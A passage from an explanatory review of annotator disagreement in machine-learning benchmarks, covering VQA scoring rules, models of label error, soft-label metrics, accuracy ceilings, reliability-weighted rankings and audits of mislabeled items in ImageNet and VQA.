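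The weakness of discarding contested items is that it changes what the benchmark tests. In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) reply to Bowman and Dahl that it loses information and hides what the task is like. The loss could be large for visual questions, since annotators disagree on nearly half of the questions in VQA by the nine-of-ten rule.

Bowman and Dahl suggest that items with a clear correct answer can still test how a model handles ambiguity. A multiple-choice question could have one debatable answer and several plainly wrong ones, and any sensible model should pick the debatable one. This works for fixed options but not for open-ended questions like those in VQA. They also say benchmarks could accept several answers or ask models for the distribution of human labels, though this would require collecting many more judgments.

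*Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) cites a study of text and image labeling in which neither better guidelines nor quality control of workers could simply resolve ambiguous cases. Amidei et al. (2018), in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks*, warn that focusing too much on agreement can do harm, because researchers who judge computer-generated text by criteria chosen to make annotators agree may reward text that is less like natural human language.

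### Disagreement as information

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that much annotator disagreement is worth keeping. Plank calls it "human label variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the different answers can't all be right. The term covers plausible differences, such as those due to ambiguity or opinion, but not errors such as slips of attention. Plank accepts a majority label for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird, but not for many others, such as whether a comment is toxic.

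Basile and colleagues point out that researchers in some fields already accept several correct answers, as when a machine translation system is scored against more than one reference translation. They argue that the same reasoning applies, if less strongly, to tasks that seem objective, such as labeling parts of speech.

A common piece of evidence that disagreement is more than noise comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a finding that disagreement on this task persists as researchers collect more ratings, and that noise alone can't explain it. Persistence is not enough to rule out noise as the whole explanation. If every annotator had a 20% chance of mislabeling an item by mistake, about a fifth of the labels would be wrong however many people answered.

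Studies that examine the causes of disagreement are more convincing. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human judgments about chatbot responses, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples. Annotation error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

Some errors remain even then, and a dataset that keeps every answer includes them. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) criticizes earlier work for overlooking that noise and meaningful variation occur together. Plank acknowledges that telling the two apart is an important unsolved problem.

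Her practical proposal doesn't depend on solving it. She asks dataset builders to release each annotator's label, at least for part of the data. Users can still calculate the majority answer from these labels, which they couldn't recover from the majority answer alone. Builders can also release both a single label and the individual ones. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a benchmark for identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Its builders release one audited label per item, along with every reviewer's choice and reasons.

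### Separating errors from real differences

A third group of researchers tries to remove disagreement caused by error and keep the rest. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) start by considering the type of task. Disagreement about how often a name appears in a document is probably error, while disagreement about whether a text is sexist largely reflects real differences between people. Image classification falls in between, because some pictures are ambiguous even with clear guidelines.

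To choose between two filters for questions to a company chatbot, Kraus and Kroll recruited 86 people to judge whether questions called for an opinion or a value judgment. They excluded six who failed an attention check. The other 80 agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, but Kraus and Kroll treated the disagreement as real and averaged the answers to each question.

Sorting by task works less well for visual questions, because a single dataset can include questions whose answers are counts, brand names or opinions. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) instead examine the reasons behind each label. They define an error as a label given for an invalid reason. Four annotators labeled 500 sentence pairs and explained their choices, and later judged whether each explanation made sense.

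Collecting and judging explanations produces direct evidence about each item, but it takes a lot of work. Weber-Genzel and colleagues needed 1,933 explanations and 7,732 judgments, more than 15 judgments per sentence pair. GPT-4, the best automatic method they tried, was less accurate than people at finding the errors. A disagreement predictor could reduce the work by selecting the items most likely to need explanations. The predictor would not help if the judges shared the same faulty reasoning.

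Statistical models can separate errors from real differences without annotators' explanations. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping consistent differences between groups. On synthetic data, its model recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining answers. A likely weakness is that the model may treat a lone annotator's answer as noise even when there is a good but unusual reason for it.

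Mistaking the cause of disagreement can also harm annotators. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which managers often treated all low-agreement labels as errors and refused to pay many of the workers, even though a problem with the task was the more likely cause of such widespread disagreement.

### A model with individual truths

Chew and colleagues offer a way to study these differences with statistics. To the four parts of their equation for an observed label (μ for the true label, β for the item, ρ for the annotator and σ for temporary circumstances), they add a term for the pairing of annotator and item. This term, δ, represents how a particular person consistently interprets a particular item. In a simple additive form,

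score = μ + δ + β + ρ + σ

The score is converted to a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and higher scores give higher probabilities.

Suppose Ana and Ben judge whether two clear pictures, one of a spider and one of a clown, look scary. Ana generally calls pictures scary more readily than Ben does, but she is especially afraid of spiders, while he is especially afraid of clowns. The table gives invented values for the score behind a "yes", with β and σ set to 0.

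| Annotator and picture | Picture (μ) | Annotator (ρ) | Pairing (δ) | Score | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, spider | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| Ana, clown | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Ben, spider | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | 27% |
| Ben, clown | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 73% |

Without the pairing term, Ana would have a 73% chance of answering "yes" to either picture, and Ben would have a 50% chance. Correcting for Ana's general tendency to answer "yes" would therefore not explain why she and Ben disagree.

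If Ben were distracted one day, σ might be −1 and his chance of calling the clown scary would fall to 50%. On another day it would return to 73%, because his fear of clowns is stable.

### What the case study found

Chew and colleagues tested their framework on the VariErr data using two definitions of error. Under the first, a label was an error if it differed from the consensus label, the one whose explanations received the most approval. Under the second, a label was an error only if the annotator later rejected their own explanation for it. The table shows how much the tendency to make errors varied between items and between annotators.

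| Source of variation | Error means differing from the consensus | Error means rejecting one's own explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.55 | Less than 0.01 |
| Annotator | 0.09 | 1.41 |

Annotators often stood by labels that were wrong by the consensus standard. Errors judged against the consensus depended mainly on the item, while errors judged by the annotators' own standards depended almost entirely on the person. Ambiguity made the odds of differing from the consensus about nine times higher, but reduced the odds of annotators rejecting their own explanations by about a third.

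The ninefold figure is partly circular. The study classified an item as ambiguous if annotators had accepted explanations for more than one label, and such an item is almost certain to receive labels that differ from the consensus.

A further analysis examined which judges accepted which labelers' explanations. The judge's strictness accounted for 49% of the variance that the model assigned to four sources, the item for 40%, the particular pair of labeler and judge for 10%, and the labeler for 1%. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this dataset better than a single shared truth.

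The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. The item mattered about four times as much as the pairing of labeler and judge, and a strict judge doesn't necessarily read sentences differently. In four of the 16 pairings, the labeler and judge were the same person, so part of the pairing effect may come from people accepting their own reasoning. All the estimates of differences between people come from four annotators.

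The study also doesn't directly measure δ, one person's stable reading of one item. That would require the same people to label the same items repeatedly. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that even a stable pattern could have a bad cause. For example, two people may agree because they use the same faulty shortcut. The framework can show where labels vary, but not which ones are valid.

### Four questions with the same split

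The table applies these ideas to four imaginary questions that each divide ten annotators six to four.

| Question | Six answer | Four answer | Is the majority answer valid? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How many people are there?" (the picture shows 23) | 20 | 23 | No | Count again on an enlarged picture |
| "What is this?" | plane | Boeing | Yes, but "Boeing" may be too | Accept both, or ask a more specific question |
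| "Does this look scary?" | yes | no | Only as a summary of these ten opinions | Keep the split and survey the relevant people |
| "Has the milk expired?" (the date is out of view) | no | unanswerable | No | Store "unanswerable", or take another picture |

The crowd question fits the traditional view because it has one correct answer. The six people who answered "20" rounded or miscounted, and storing a 60% share for "20" would treat their mistake as an opinion. An adjudicator can determine the correct label by marking each person in the picture, regardless of the vote.

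For the aircraft, the majority answer is correct but incomplete, so a benchmark that stores only "plane" will mark an equally good answer wrong. Researchers from all three groups could agree to accept both answers, and Bowman and Dahl explicitly allow this if trustworthy annotators support each one. Someone should still check the manufacturer, because four people may have mistaken an Airbus for a Boeing.

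The scary picture fits Plank's view best. The majority answer can't be correct for everyone, and it may not even be the most common opinion. If only 45% of all people found the picture scary, there would still be a 26% chance that at least six of ten annotators answered "yes". A benchmark that tests object recognition can drop the question, but one that tests whether models can predict people's reactions needs to record how answers split among the people whose reactions matter.

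The milk question shows the need to establish the cause of a disagreement before keeping or discarding the minority answer. The six people who answered "no" were guessing. The milk may well be fresh, but nothing in the picture supports that answer. The four dissenters gave the valid label, and keeping the split would treat guesses as a point of view. More annotator training would not help if, as in VQA, the instructions never offered "unanswerable" as a reply.

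All four questions have an entropy of 0.97 bits, so even a perfect predictor of entropy would give them the same score. A builder could use that score to see that the labels need attention, but not to decide what to do about them. Harvey and colleagues suggest letting annotators mark an item as impossible to label, which would identify the milk question. They also suggest asking the same people again later, which would identify the scary picture, since opinions should be more stable than guesses or miscounts.

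### Why agreement does not prove validity

Annotators can agree closely because they follow rules that fail to capture what the label is meant to measure. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who sorted television programs by how violent they were. The researchers worked hard to make annotators agree, and succeeded. But they ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime, and few viewers would have agreed with that grouping.

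Annotators can also share a cultural assumption. If ten American workers see a photograph of rice, fish and soup, all ten may answer that the meal is dinner, though in Japan it could be breakfast. Their answers would not reveal the problem, and ten more American workers would probably give the same answer.

When annotators disagree, a majority vote can remove the best-informed answer. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that this is a risk for objective questions as well as matters of opinion. One annotator in ten might recognize a rare plant or a coded insult that the other nine miss. Fazelpour and Fleisher don't think every dissenting answer deserves weight, because not all disagreement is relevant. They also caution that someone can belong to a marginalized group without having the knowledge that can come with that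 position.

Agreement is still useful evidence that a label is correct. In *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), two annotators labeled how scientific papers misrepresent the work they cite. A machine learning expert then checked the labels they agreed on and found almost all of them correct. The check was small, since only 64 examples had labels from both annotators, and the expert didn't check the examples they disagreed on.

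How strongly agreement is evidence for an answer depends on whether annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose two people each have an 80% chance of answering a yes/no question correctly. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is correct 94% of the time. If 10% of the questions contain a misleading clue that fools both of them, and they answer the rest independently with 80% accuracy, the answers they agree on are correct only 81% of the time.

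### What more labels can and cannot fix

Repeated labeling makes the majority answer more reliable, but it makes the answer more accurate only if most people tend to be right. It can't correct a mistake that everyone makes, such as counting eight birds because the ninth is in shadow.

A mistake that only some people make can have a worse effect. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would answer "20" to the crowd question and 40% would correctly answer "23". The table shows what happens when separate groups of different sizes each choose an answer by majority vote.

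| Annotators per group | Chance that two groups choose the same label | Chance that a group's label is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 40% |
| 11 | 63% | 25% |
| 101 | 96% | 2% |

When 60% of people miscount and give the same wrong number, larger groups agree with each other more, but on the wrong answer. If 60% counted correctly instead, the same increase in group size would raise the accuracy of the majority answer from 60% to 98%. The annotators' answers alone can't show which case applies. Studies that define the correct label as the one a majority of all possible annotators would choose, as Dorner and Hardt do, rule out this kind of error by definition.

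To check validity, a builder needs evidence from outside the vote, such as an enlarged photograph, the date on the milk carton, or answers from people in another country. Eight of the ten researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed informally checked some of their labels by hand, but did not publish the results. Several also knew that high agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels, but felt they had to report agreement for others to accept their data.

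## How split answers change scores and rankings

Even when nobody knows which answer to a question is valid, a benchmark still has to score every response. VQA does this without choosing a single correct answer. Its basic rule compares a model's response with the recorded answers:

score = min(n / 3, 1)

The score depends on n, the number of annotators who gave the same answer as the model. One match earns a third of a point, two earn two thirds, and three or more earn full credit. If seven annotators answered "yes" and three answered "no", either answer would get full credit. If ten annotators gave ten different answers, no response could earn more than a third of a point.

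### The official version of the rule

The official code gives slightly lower scores. According to the VQA website, the code applies the rule to every possible group of nine annotators and averages the ten results. Suppose a response matches three of the ten annotators. Seven of the groups contain all three matches and score 1. The other three contain only two matches and score two thirds, so the average is 0.9.

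*The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (2018) lists the credit a response gets for matching annotators' answers as 0.3 for one match, 0.6 for two, 0.9 for three and 1 for four or more. If seven annotators answer "yes" and three answer "no", "yes" scores 1 and "no" scores 0.9. When all ten answers differ, no response scores more than 0.3.

Leaving out one annotator makes models' scores comparable with the annotators' own, since each annotator can only be compared with the other nine. The last column of the table shows the ten annotators' average score under the basic rule.

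| Split of ten answers | Most common answer | Next most common | Average annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | – | 1.00 |
| 9–1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| 7–3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 5–5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 7–1–1–1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| 4–2–1–1–1–1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| ten different answers | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The 4–2–1–1–1–1 split comes from the question about how many people can fit in two buses. A model that answers "100" gets full credit, while the average annotator gets less than half. Models can therefore outscore people on VQA by learning which answer is most popular. Bowman and Dahl describe the same problem for majority labels.

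The rule also treats popular mistakes the same as good alternatives, because any answer that at least four people give earns full credit. That is fair if six people say "plane" and four say "Boeing", but if six people give the same wrong count for a crowd and four give the right one, both counts earn full credit.

The cap on credit for scattered answers has little effect on the overall score, because at least three annotators agreed on an answer to about 95% of the photograph questions in Gurari and Grauman's early study. If all of those questions allowed full credit, the highest possible overall score would be about 98%.

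Some software, including a scoring tool in the language research library AllenNLP, uses the basic rule without the averaging. The two versions' scores can differ by up to 0.1 on a question, so a fair ranking needs to score every model with the same version.

### How contested questions can decide a ranking

Suppose a benchmark stores one majority label per question, and annotators disagreed on a fifth of the questions. Models A and B do equally well on the clear questions, but A matches the majority label 15 percentage points more often on the contested ones. A's overall lead is then 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points.

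Now suppose B is 2 points better on the clear questions. This gives B an advantage of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points overall, so A still comes first by 1.4 points. Whether A deserves first place depends on the contested labels. If they are valid, A is better at hard questions, but if many of them are miscounts or guesses, A may just be better at reproducing people's mistakes.

VQA's rule could reverse the order without any change in either model's responses. If the contested questions were all yes/no questions on which annotators split seven to three, choosing the less popular answer would lower the score on a question by only 0.1. A's 15-point advantage on those questions would shrink to 1.5 points, or 0.3 points overall, and B would lead by 1.3 points.

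A model loses a full point for a wrong answer to a yes/no question if people are unanimous, 0.7 after a nine-one split, 0.4 after eight-two, 0.1 after seven-three and nothing after six-four. The rule therefore gives contested yes/no questions little influence over rankings. It reduces the influence of contested open-ended questions less, because a model can still give an answer that nobody recorded.

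### Accuracy when people are unsure

Reporting scores for contested questions separately is one way to check whether those questions affect a comparison. Lan, Frassinelli and Plank (2024) did something similar for two models in *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement*, grouping VQA questions by how sure the annotators were.

Lan and colleagues measured uncertainty using the annotators' own statements about whether they had answered correctly, counting "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0.01. They averaged these values among the people who gave the same answer, then averaged the results across the different answers and sorted the questions into three groups of equal size. They left out questions with unanimous answers, which removed 39% of the 5,303 questions available for the stronger model, BEiT3.

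Distance in the table is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the human distribution, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

| Human uncertainty | Different answers per question | LXMERT accuracy | BEiT3 accuracy | BEiT3 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.06 | 0.761 | 0.921 | 0.455 |
| Medium | 3.97 | 0.675 | 0.845 | 0.437 |
| High | 4.82 | 0.576 | 0.759 | 0.416 |

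BEiT3's accuracy fell by 16 points from the low-uncertainty questions to the high-uncertainty ones, but its probabilities moved slightly closer to the human distribution. Two other measures of distance showed the same pattern, as did LXMERT. Lan and colleagues suggest that a model can do well on low-uncertainty questions by learning one dominant answer and ignoring the alternatives.

BEiT3 beat LXMERT by 16 points in the low group, 17 in the medium and 18 in the high. The ranking therefore didn't depend on contested questions, although the comparison is approximate because the two models answered different samples of questions.

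Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the scoring rule rather than from uncertainty itself. The less certain annotators were, the more their answers varied, so even the best response could match fewer of them. Lan and colleagues don't report the highest possible score for each group, so it is unclear how much the scoring rule contributes.

The distance results also depend on an unusual definition of the human distribution. It appears to weight each answer by its supporters' average confidence, regardless of how many supporters it has. Suppose ten people are equally confident, and eight answer "green", one answers "yellow" and one answers "blue". Each answer would get a weight of one third. A model that correctly gave "green" an 80% share and the others 10% each would have a distance of 0.47. This penalty is greatest when one answer dominates, which may be why both models seemed further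 from people on the low-uncertainty questions.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Lan and colleagues described BEiT3 as the best VQA model at the time, and LXMERT was an earlier leader. Both models assigned probabilities to a fixed list of possible answers. Newer vision-language models usually write free-form answers, so the pattern may not hold for them.

### Calibrating to accuracy or to people

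Lan and colleagues also tested whether adjusting the models' confidence would bring them closer to people. They used temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw score for each answer by a number T before converting the scores to probabilities. A T below 1 makes the model more confident, and a T above 1 less. A 70–30 prediction becomes about 80–20 when T is 0.6 and about 60–40 when T is 2. The most likely answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

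The temperature T was first chosen to match each model's confidence as closely as possible to its VQA accuracy. For BEiT3, a T of 0.6 reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.094 to 0.039, but increased the distance from the distribution of human answers from 0.436 to 0.488. LXMERT needed almost no adjustment, and its distance barely changed.

VQA's lenient scoring probably explains part of the conflict. Suppose people are evenly split between two answers and a model gives each a probability of 50%. The model has predicted the split exactly, but either answer earns full credit, so the model looks underconfident when its confidence is compared with its score. Calibrating it to accuracy would raise its confidence.

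When Lan and colleagues instead set T to 2 to match people, BEiT3's distance from the human distribution fell to 0.340 and LXMERT's to 0.354. BEiT3 was hardly better at reproducing that distribution, even though it was 17 points more accurate. This comparison has the same weakness as the previous one, because a distribution that ignores how many people gave each answer favors models that spread their probability widely.

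### Scoring against soft labels

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) distinguishes three ways to score a classifier when annotators disagree. You can check whether its answer matches that of a randomly chosen annotator, check whether it matches the majority answer, or compare its probabilities with a soft label.

A common score for the third approach is cross-entropy:

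cross-entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of people who gave answer i and qᵢ is the model's probability for it. Lower scores are better. The lowest possible score equals the entropy of the human answers, and a model reaches it only by predicting the shares exactly.

Suppose 80% of people call a comment offensive. One model predicts 80% and another predicts 99%. Both would answer "offensive", so their accuracy is the same, but their cross-entropy is 0.72 and 1.34 bits, respectively. The second model scores worse because it gives only a 1% probability to a view that 20% of people hold.

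With only a few annotators, the soft label is unreliable. If three random people judge the comment, there is a 51% chance that all three call it offensive. The recorded share is then 100%, and the overconfident model looks better than the accurate one. Over many such comments, these errors cancel out for cross-entropy but not for total variation. The table shows the expected average scores if every comment has a true 80–20 split.

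| Measure (lower is better) | Model that predicts 80% | Model that predicts 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, any number of annotators | 0.72 | 1.34 |
| Total variation, 3 annotators | 0.205 | 0.200 |
| Total variation, 10 annotators | 0.097 | 0.192 |

With three annotators, the overconfident model scores slightly better on total variation than the model whose predictions are exactly right. With ten, the accurate model scores clearly better. A benchmark with few annotators per item therefore needs a carefully chosen soft-label measure. Even with cross-entropy, it needs many items for the errors to cancel out.

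### Accuracy ceilings

Disagreement can also limit how high an accuracy score can go. If 60% of people think a message expresses anger and 40% think it expresses sadness, a model that gives one answer can match a randomly chosen annotator at most 60% of the time. The unavoidable error for an item is

1 − max pᵢ

where max pᵢ is the share of people behind the most common answer. This ceiling doesn't apply to majority labels, which a model could match every time.

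A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. When opinion splits 80–20, two random people agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always gives the majority answer matches a random person 80% of the time. Inoshita cites a 2022 simulation study by Richie and colleagues, which also found that agreement between annotators does not limit a model's performance.

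The true ceiling is hard to estimate because it depends on how all potential annotators would split. Inoshita estimated it on GoEmotions, a collection of texts labeled for emotion by an average of 3.4 people each, with the labels grouped into seven categories. Inoshita split each text's annotators into two groups, using one to estimate the ceiling and the other to score the classifier, so that the same labels didn't determine both.

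The estimate of unavoidable error depended heavily on the statistical method. Taking the recorded shares at face value gave 25.8%, while a method that corrects for small samples gave 39.1%. A widely available classifier had an error of 38.8%, so a better model could remove a third of its errors under the first estimate but could not improve on it under the second.

Recorded shares underestimate disagreement because a few people often agree by chance. For a text with a true 80–20 split, the entropy is 0.72 bits, but the average entropy of three recorded labels is only 0.44 bits. The apparent unavoidable error is 16% instead of 20%. A standard approximation for the bias in entropy is

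bias ≈ −(K − 1) / (2n ln 2)

where K is the number of labels that people might plausibly choose and n is the number of annotators. With five plausible labels and three annotators, the estimate is about 1 bit too low. The approximation is rough for such small samples, but it shows why the problem is worse for emotions than for yes/no questions.

Careless labels can make people seem more divided than they are, so a benchmark builder may mistake fixable noise for a limit on what models can achieve. Inoshita therefore estimated how often each annotator's labels were noise.

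Estimates of the unavoidable share of the classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103% across the different methods. A share above 100% is impossible because the classifier would have made fewer errors than the minimum. Inoshita treats such a figure as a warning that the ceiling is wrong or that test labels have leaked into training, not as evidence of superhuman performance. After also varying the settings of the noise model, Inoshita concludes only that at least about 33% of the classifier's error on GoEmotions is unavoidable.

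Estimates of unavoidable error seem to vary less when more annotators label each text. On an English emotion dataset with about 8.5 annotators per text, they were about 5 points apart, compared with 13 on GoEmotions. The two datasets also use different categories, so the number of annotators may not account for the whole difference.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

Sampling noise affects rankings as well as ceilings. If an item's majority label depends on one vote, removing one annotator can change the label, and enough such changes can reorder the systems. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, ICML 2026) proposes a scoring method meant to make rankings depend less on which annotators took part.

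The method applies when people rate the quality of systems' responses, for example as incorrect, partly correct or correct. It works in four steps:

1. It takes the majority rating of each response as a first guess at its true quality.
2. It estimates how each annotator rates responses of each true quality. A strict annotator, for example, may often call correct responses partly correct.
3. It uses these estimates to calculate the probability that each response is incorrect, partly correct or correct. It then updates the estimates for the annotators and repeats the process until the results settle.
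4. It gives each response its expected credit, usually counting the three levels as 0, 0.5 and 1. A system's score is the average credit of its responses.

As a simplified example, suppose a response is equally likely to be right or wrong before anyone rates it. Two annotators who are each 60% accurate call it right, and one who is 95% accurate calls it wrong. The odds that it is right are (0.6/0.4)² × (0.05/0.95), or about 0.12 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.11. A majority vote would give the response full credit, but STABLEVAL would give it about 0.11.

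Dawid–Skene, a method from 1979, estimates annotators' reliability in much the same way but then keeps only the most likely label. Bonagiri and colleagues keep the probability of each label, so a small change in the evidence usually causes only a small change in the score.

They tested stability by repeatedly ranking the systems with random subsets of the annotators. The table shows how much a system's rank typically varied, measured by the standard deviation. Lower values mean more stable rankings.

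| Dataset | Systems | Annotators | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot responses) | 6 | 65 | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse (abusive conversations) | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS (factual accuracy of summaries) | 2 | 169 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR (medical summaries) | 6 | 2 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

On MT-Bench, STABLEVAL reduced the variation in ranks by about a quarter compared with majority vote. On MSLR, which had only 39 responses and two annotators, it made rankings less stable. The other two datasets each had only two systems, whose order never changed under any method.

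On MT-Bench, STABLEVAL ranked the six chatbots in the same order as majority vote when all the annotators were included, although it raised one chatbot's score from 0.478 to 0.622. The way ties were counted had more effect on the ranking. GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 Turbo by 0.847 to 0.840 when a tie counted as half a win, but trailed by 0.930 to 0.939 when it counted as a full win.

Some of the apparent disagreement on MT-Bench may also come from how Bonagiri and colleagues converted the data. The annotators compared pairs of chatbots, and the conversion turned each win, tie or loss into a rating of the response. A response that beat a weak chatbot and lost to a strong one would look contested even if every annotator agreed on both comparisons.

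In simulations with known true scores, STABLEVAL ordered the systems correctly 99.8% of the time when 40% of the annotators were adversarial, compared with 98.8% for majority vote. But with only three labels per item, it estimated the systems' scores less accurately than majority vote did. Dawid–Skene estimated the scores most accurately in every setting.

A stable ranking can also be wrong. STABLEVAL estimates annotators' reliability from how well their ratings fit with everyone else's, and it assumes that their errors are independent. If most annotators share a misconception, it may give less weight to the few who are right.

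### When human agreement sets the standard

Some benchmarks have no correct answers apart from people's judgments, so the level of human agreement becomes the standard for models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

An AI model wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

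Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments made with strong confidence after discussion. These figures compare researchers from different discussion pairs, so the increase can't come simply from partners persuading each other.

The discussions also showed why the researchers had disagreed. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreements to someone misreading a proposal and 9% to someone not knowing about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work, and 21% from different views on what makes research valuable. Discussion can correct a misreading fairly easily, but two informed researchers may still disagree about what is worth studying.

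To get clearer labels, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They also limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of them.

Both figures are uncertain. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals without discussing them with the person who set the label, so Baig and colleagues compared scores that could come from two different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where one outside researcher had scored both proposals. The estimate for people ranged from 70% to 82% when they varied which pairs to keep.

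The human estimate also leaves out seven pairs with tied outside scores. Models had to judge all 92 pairs and got half credit if they gave both proposals the same probability. Giving the human ties half credit too would lower the 77% to about 75%, so leaving them out explains little of the gap.

The models' scores are too close to chance to rank them. With 92 pairs, random guessing would produce scores between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, and 18 of the 19 models fell within that range. If all 19 had guessed independently, the top score would have averaged about 60%, the same as Fable 5's score.

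Other results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it used more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score proposals one at a time. It agreed with 69% of the labels for the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it agreed with only about four of the labels for the other 18 pairs. On pairs that shared a question, models tended to focus on how well each proposal answered it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question improved their accuracy on these pairs by 17 points.

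The 77% is a useful comparison, but a model that learned what most researchers prefer could match the labels more often than a typical researcher does. It might also do better by learning the preferences of the one researcher who supplied about 40% of the labels.

Higher agreement with the labels wouldn't necessarily mean better judgment about research. The researchers had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals individually, about six minutes per proposal, and then an hour for discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A stronger test would be to carry out some of the proposals and check whether the preferred ones led to better research.

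## Finding wrong and ambiguous labels in existing benchmarks

Contested labels can change how models rank, so it matters which labels in a published benchmark are wrong. Few auditors can recheck thousands of questions by hand, so they need a warning sign for which ones to check first. There are three candidates.

| Warning sign | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators split | Several recorded answers per question | Mistakes that most annotators share |
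| A disagreement predictor expects a split | The question, its image if there is one, and a predictor trained on similar questions | Wrong labels on clear questions |
| Strong models fail, or answer in an unexpected pattern | The stored label and answers from models, preferably dozens of them | Wrong labels that models also give |

Many benchmarks store only one answer per question, which rules out the first sign. A predictor can still flag questions with unclear wording, but clearly worded questions can have wrong labels too. GSM8K, for example, has a problem about two neighbors who each eat four apples a day. Together they eat 240 apples in 30 days, but the stored answer is 150, as Land and Bikel (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. People would almost certainly agree on 240, so a good predictor of disagreement would not flag the problem. Recent audits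 have relied mainly on models' answers.

### Why hard benchmarks collect bad labels

When models do too well on a benchmark, builders often make a harder one from the questions models still fail. But a correct answer also counts as a failure if the stored label is wrong.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. People had relabeled its 50,000 validation photographs twice. By the main relabeling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the photographs that all 66 of Guo's main classifiers got wrong, 61% were mislabeled. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects, so a classifier could reasonably name a different one. Only 11% were correctly labeled photographs of a single object, which are the ones the builder of a hard benchmark wants.

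Requiring more classifiers to disagree with a label before flagging it makes each flag more likely to be correct, but misses more wrong labels. When a single classifier, ResNet-50, disagreed with a photograph's label, the label was wrong 28% of the time. Guo's counts imply that these photographs included 59% of all the wrong labels. The photographs whose labels all 66 classifiers disagreed with included only about 21%. For the other wrong labels, at least one classifier gave the same wrong label as the benchmark.

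The share of wrong labels among a classifier's errors also rose with its accuracy, from 18% for AlexNet, an early network, to 42% for the most accurate of the 66 classifiers. A benchmark builder who uses today's best models as a filter may therefore collect more wrong labels than earlier builders did.

### Disputed answers in VQA

Guo also tested six vision-language models on 50,000 validation questions from the second version of VQA. Ten annotators answered each question, and the most common answer is the official one. Guo calls the official answer disputed if four or fewer annotators gave it. This shows that annotators disagreed, but it doesn't confirm that the official answer is wrong.

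| Questions | Disputed (four or fewer gave the official answer) | Three or fewer gave it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19% | 13% |
| One model fails (median) | 44% | – |
| Three models fail (median) | 59% | – |
| All six models fail | 66% | 53% |

One question that all six models failed asks why an animal's stripe is "this way". The official answer, "photoshop", came from one person. Others wrote "heredity", "painted" and "birth defect", and the models' answers included "genetics" and "camouflage".

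Part of this pattern is unavoidable. A model has little chance of matching an answer that only one person in ten gave, however capable it is. Guo's models had to match the official answer exactly. Guo also tried a looser rule, closer to VQA's own, that counted a model's answer as a failure only if fewer than three annotators had given it. Under that rule, 77% of the questions that every model failed were disputed, but no model can pass a question that received ten different answers.

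The results differ sharply by answer type.

| Answer type | Disputed, all questions | Disputed, all six models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 0.2% | 1% |
| Number | 20% | 52% |
| Other | 34% | 79% |

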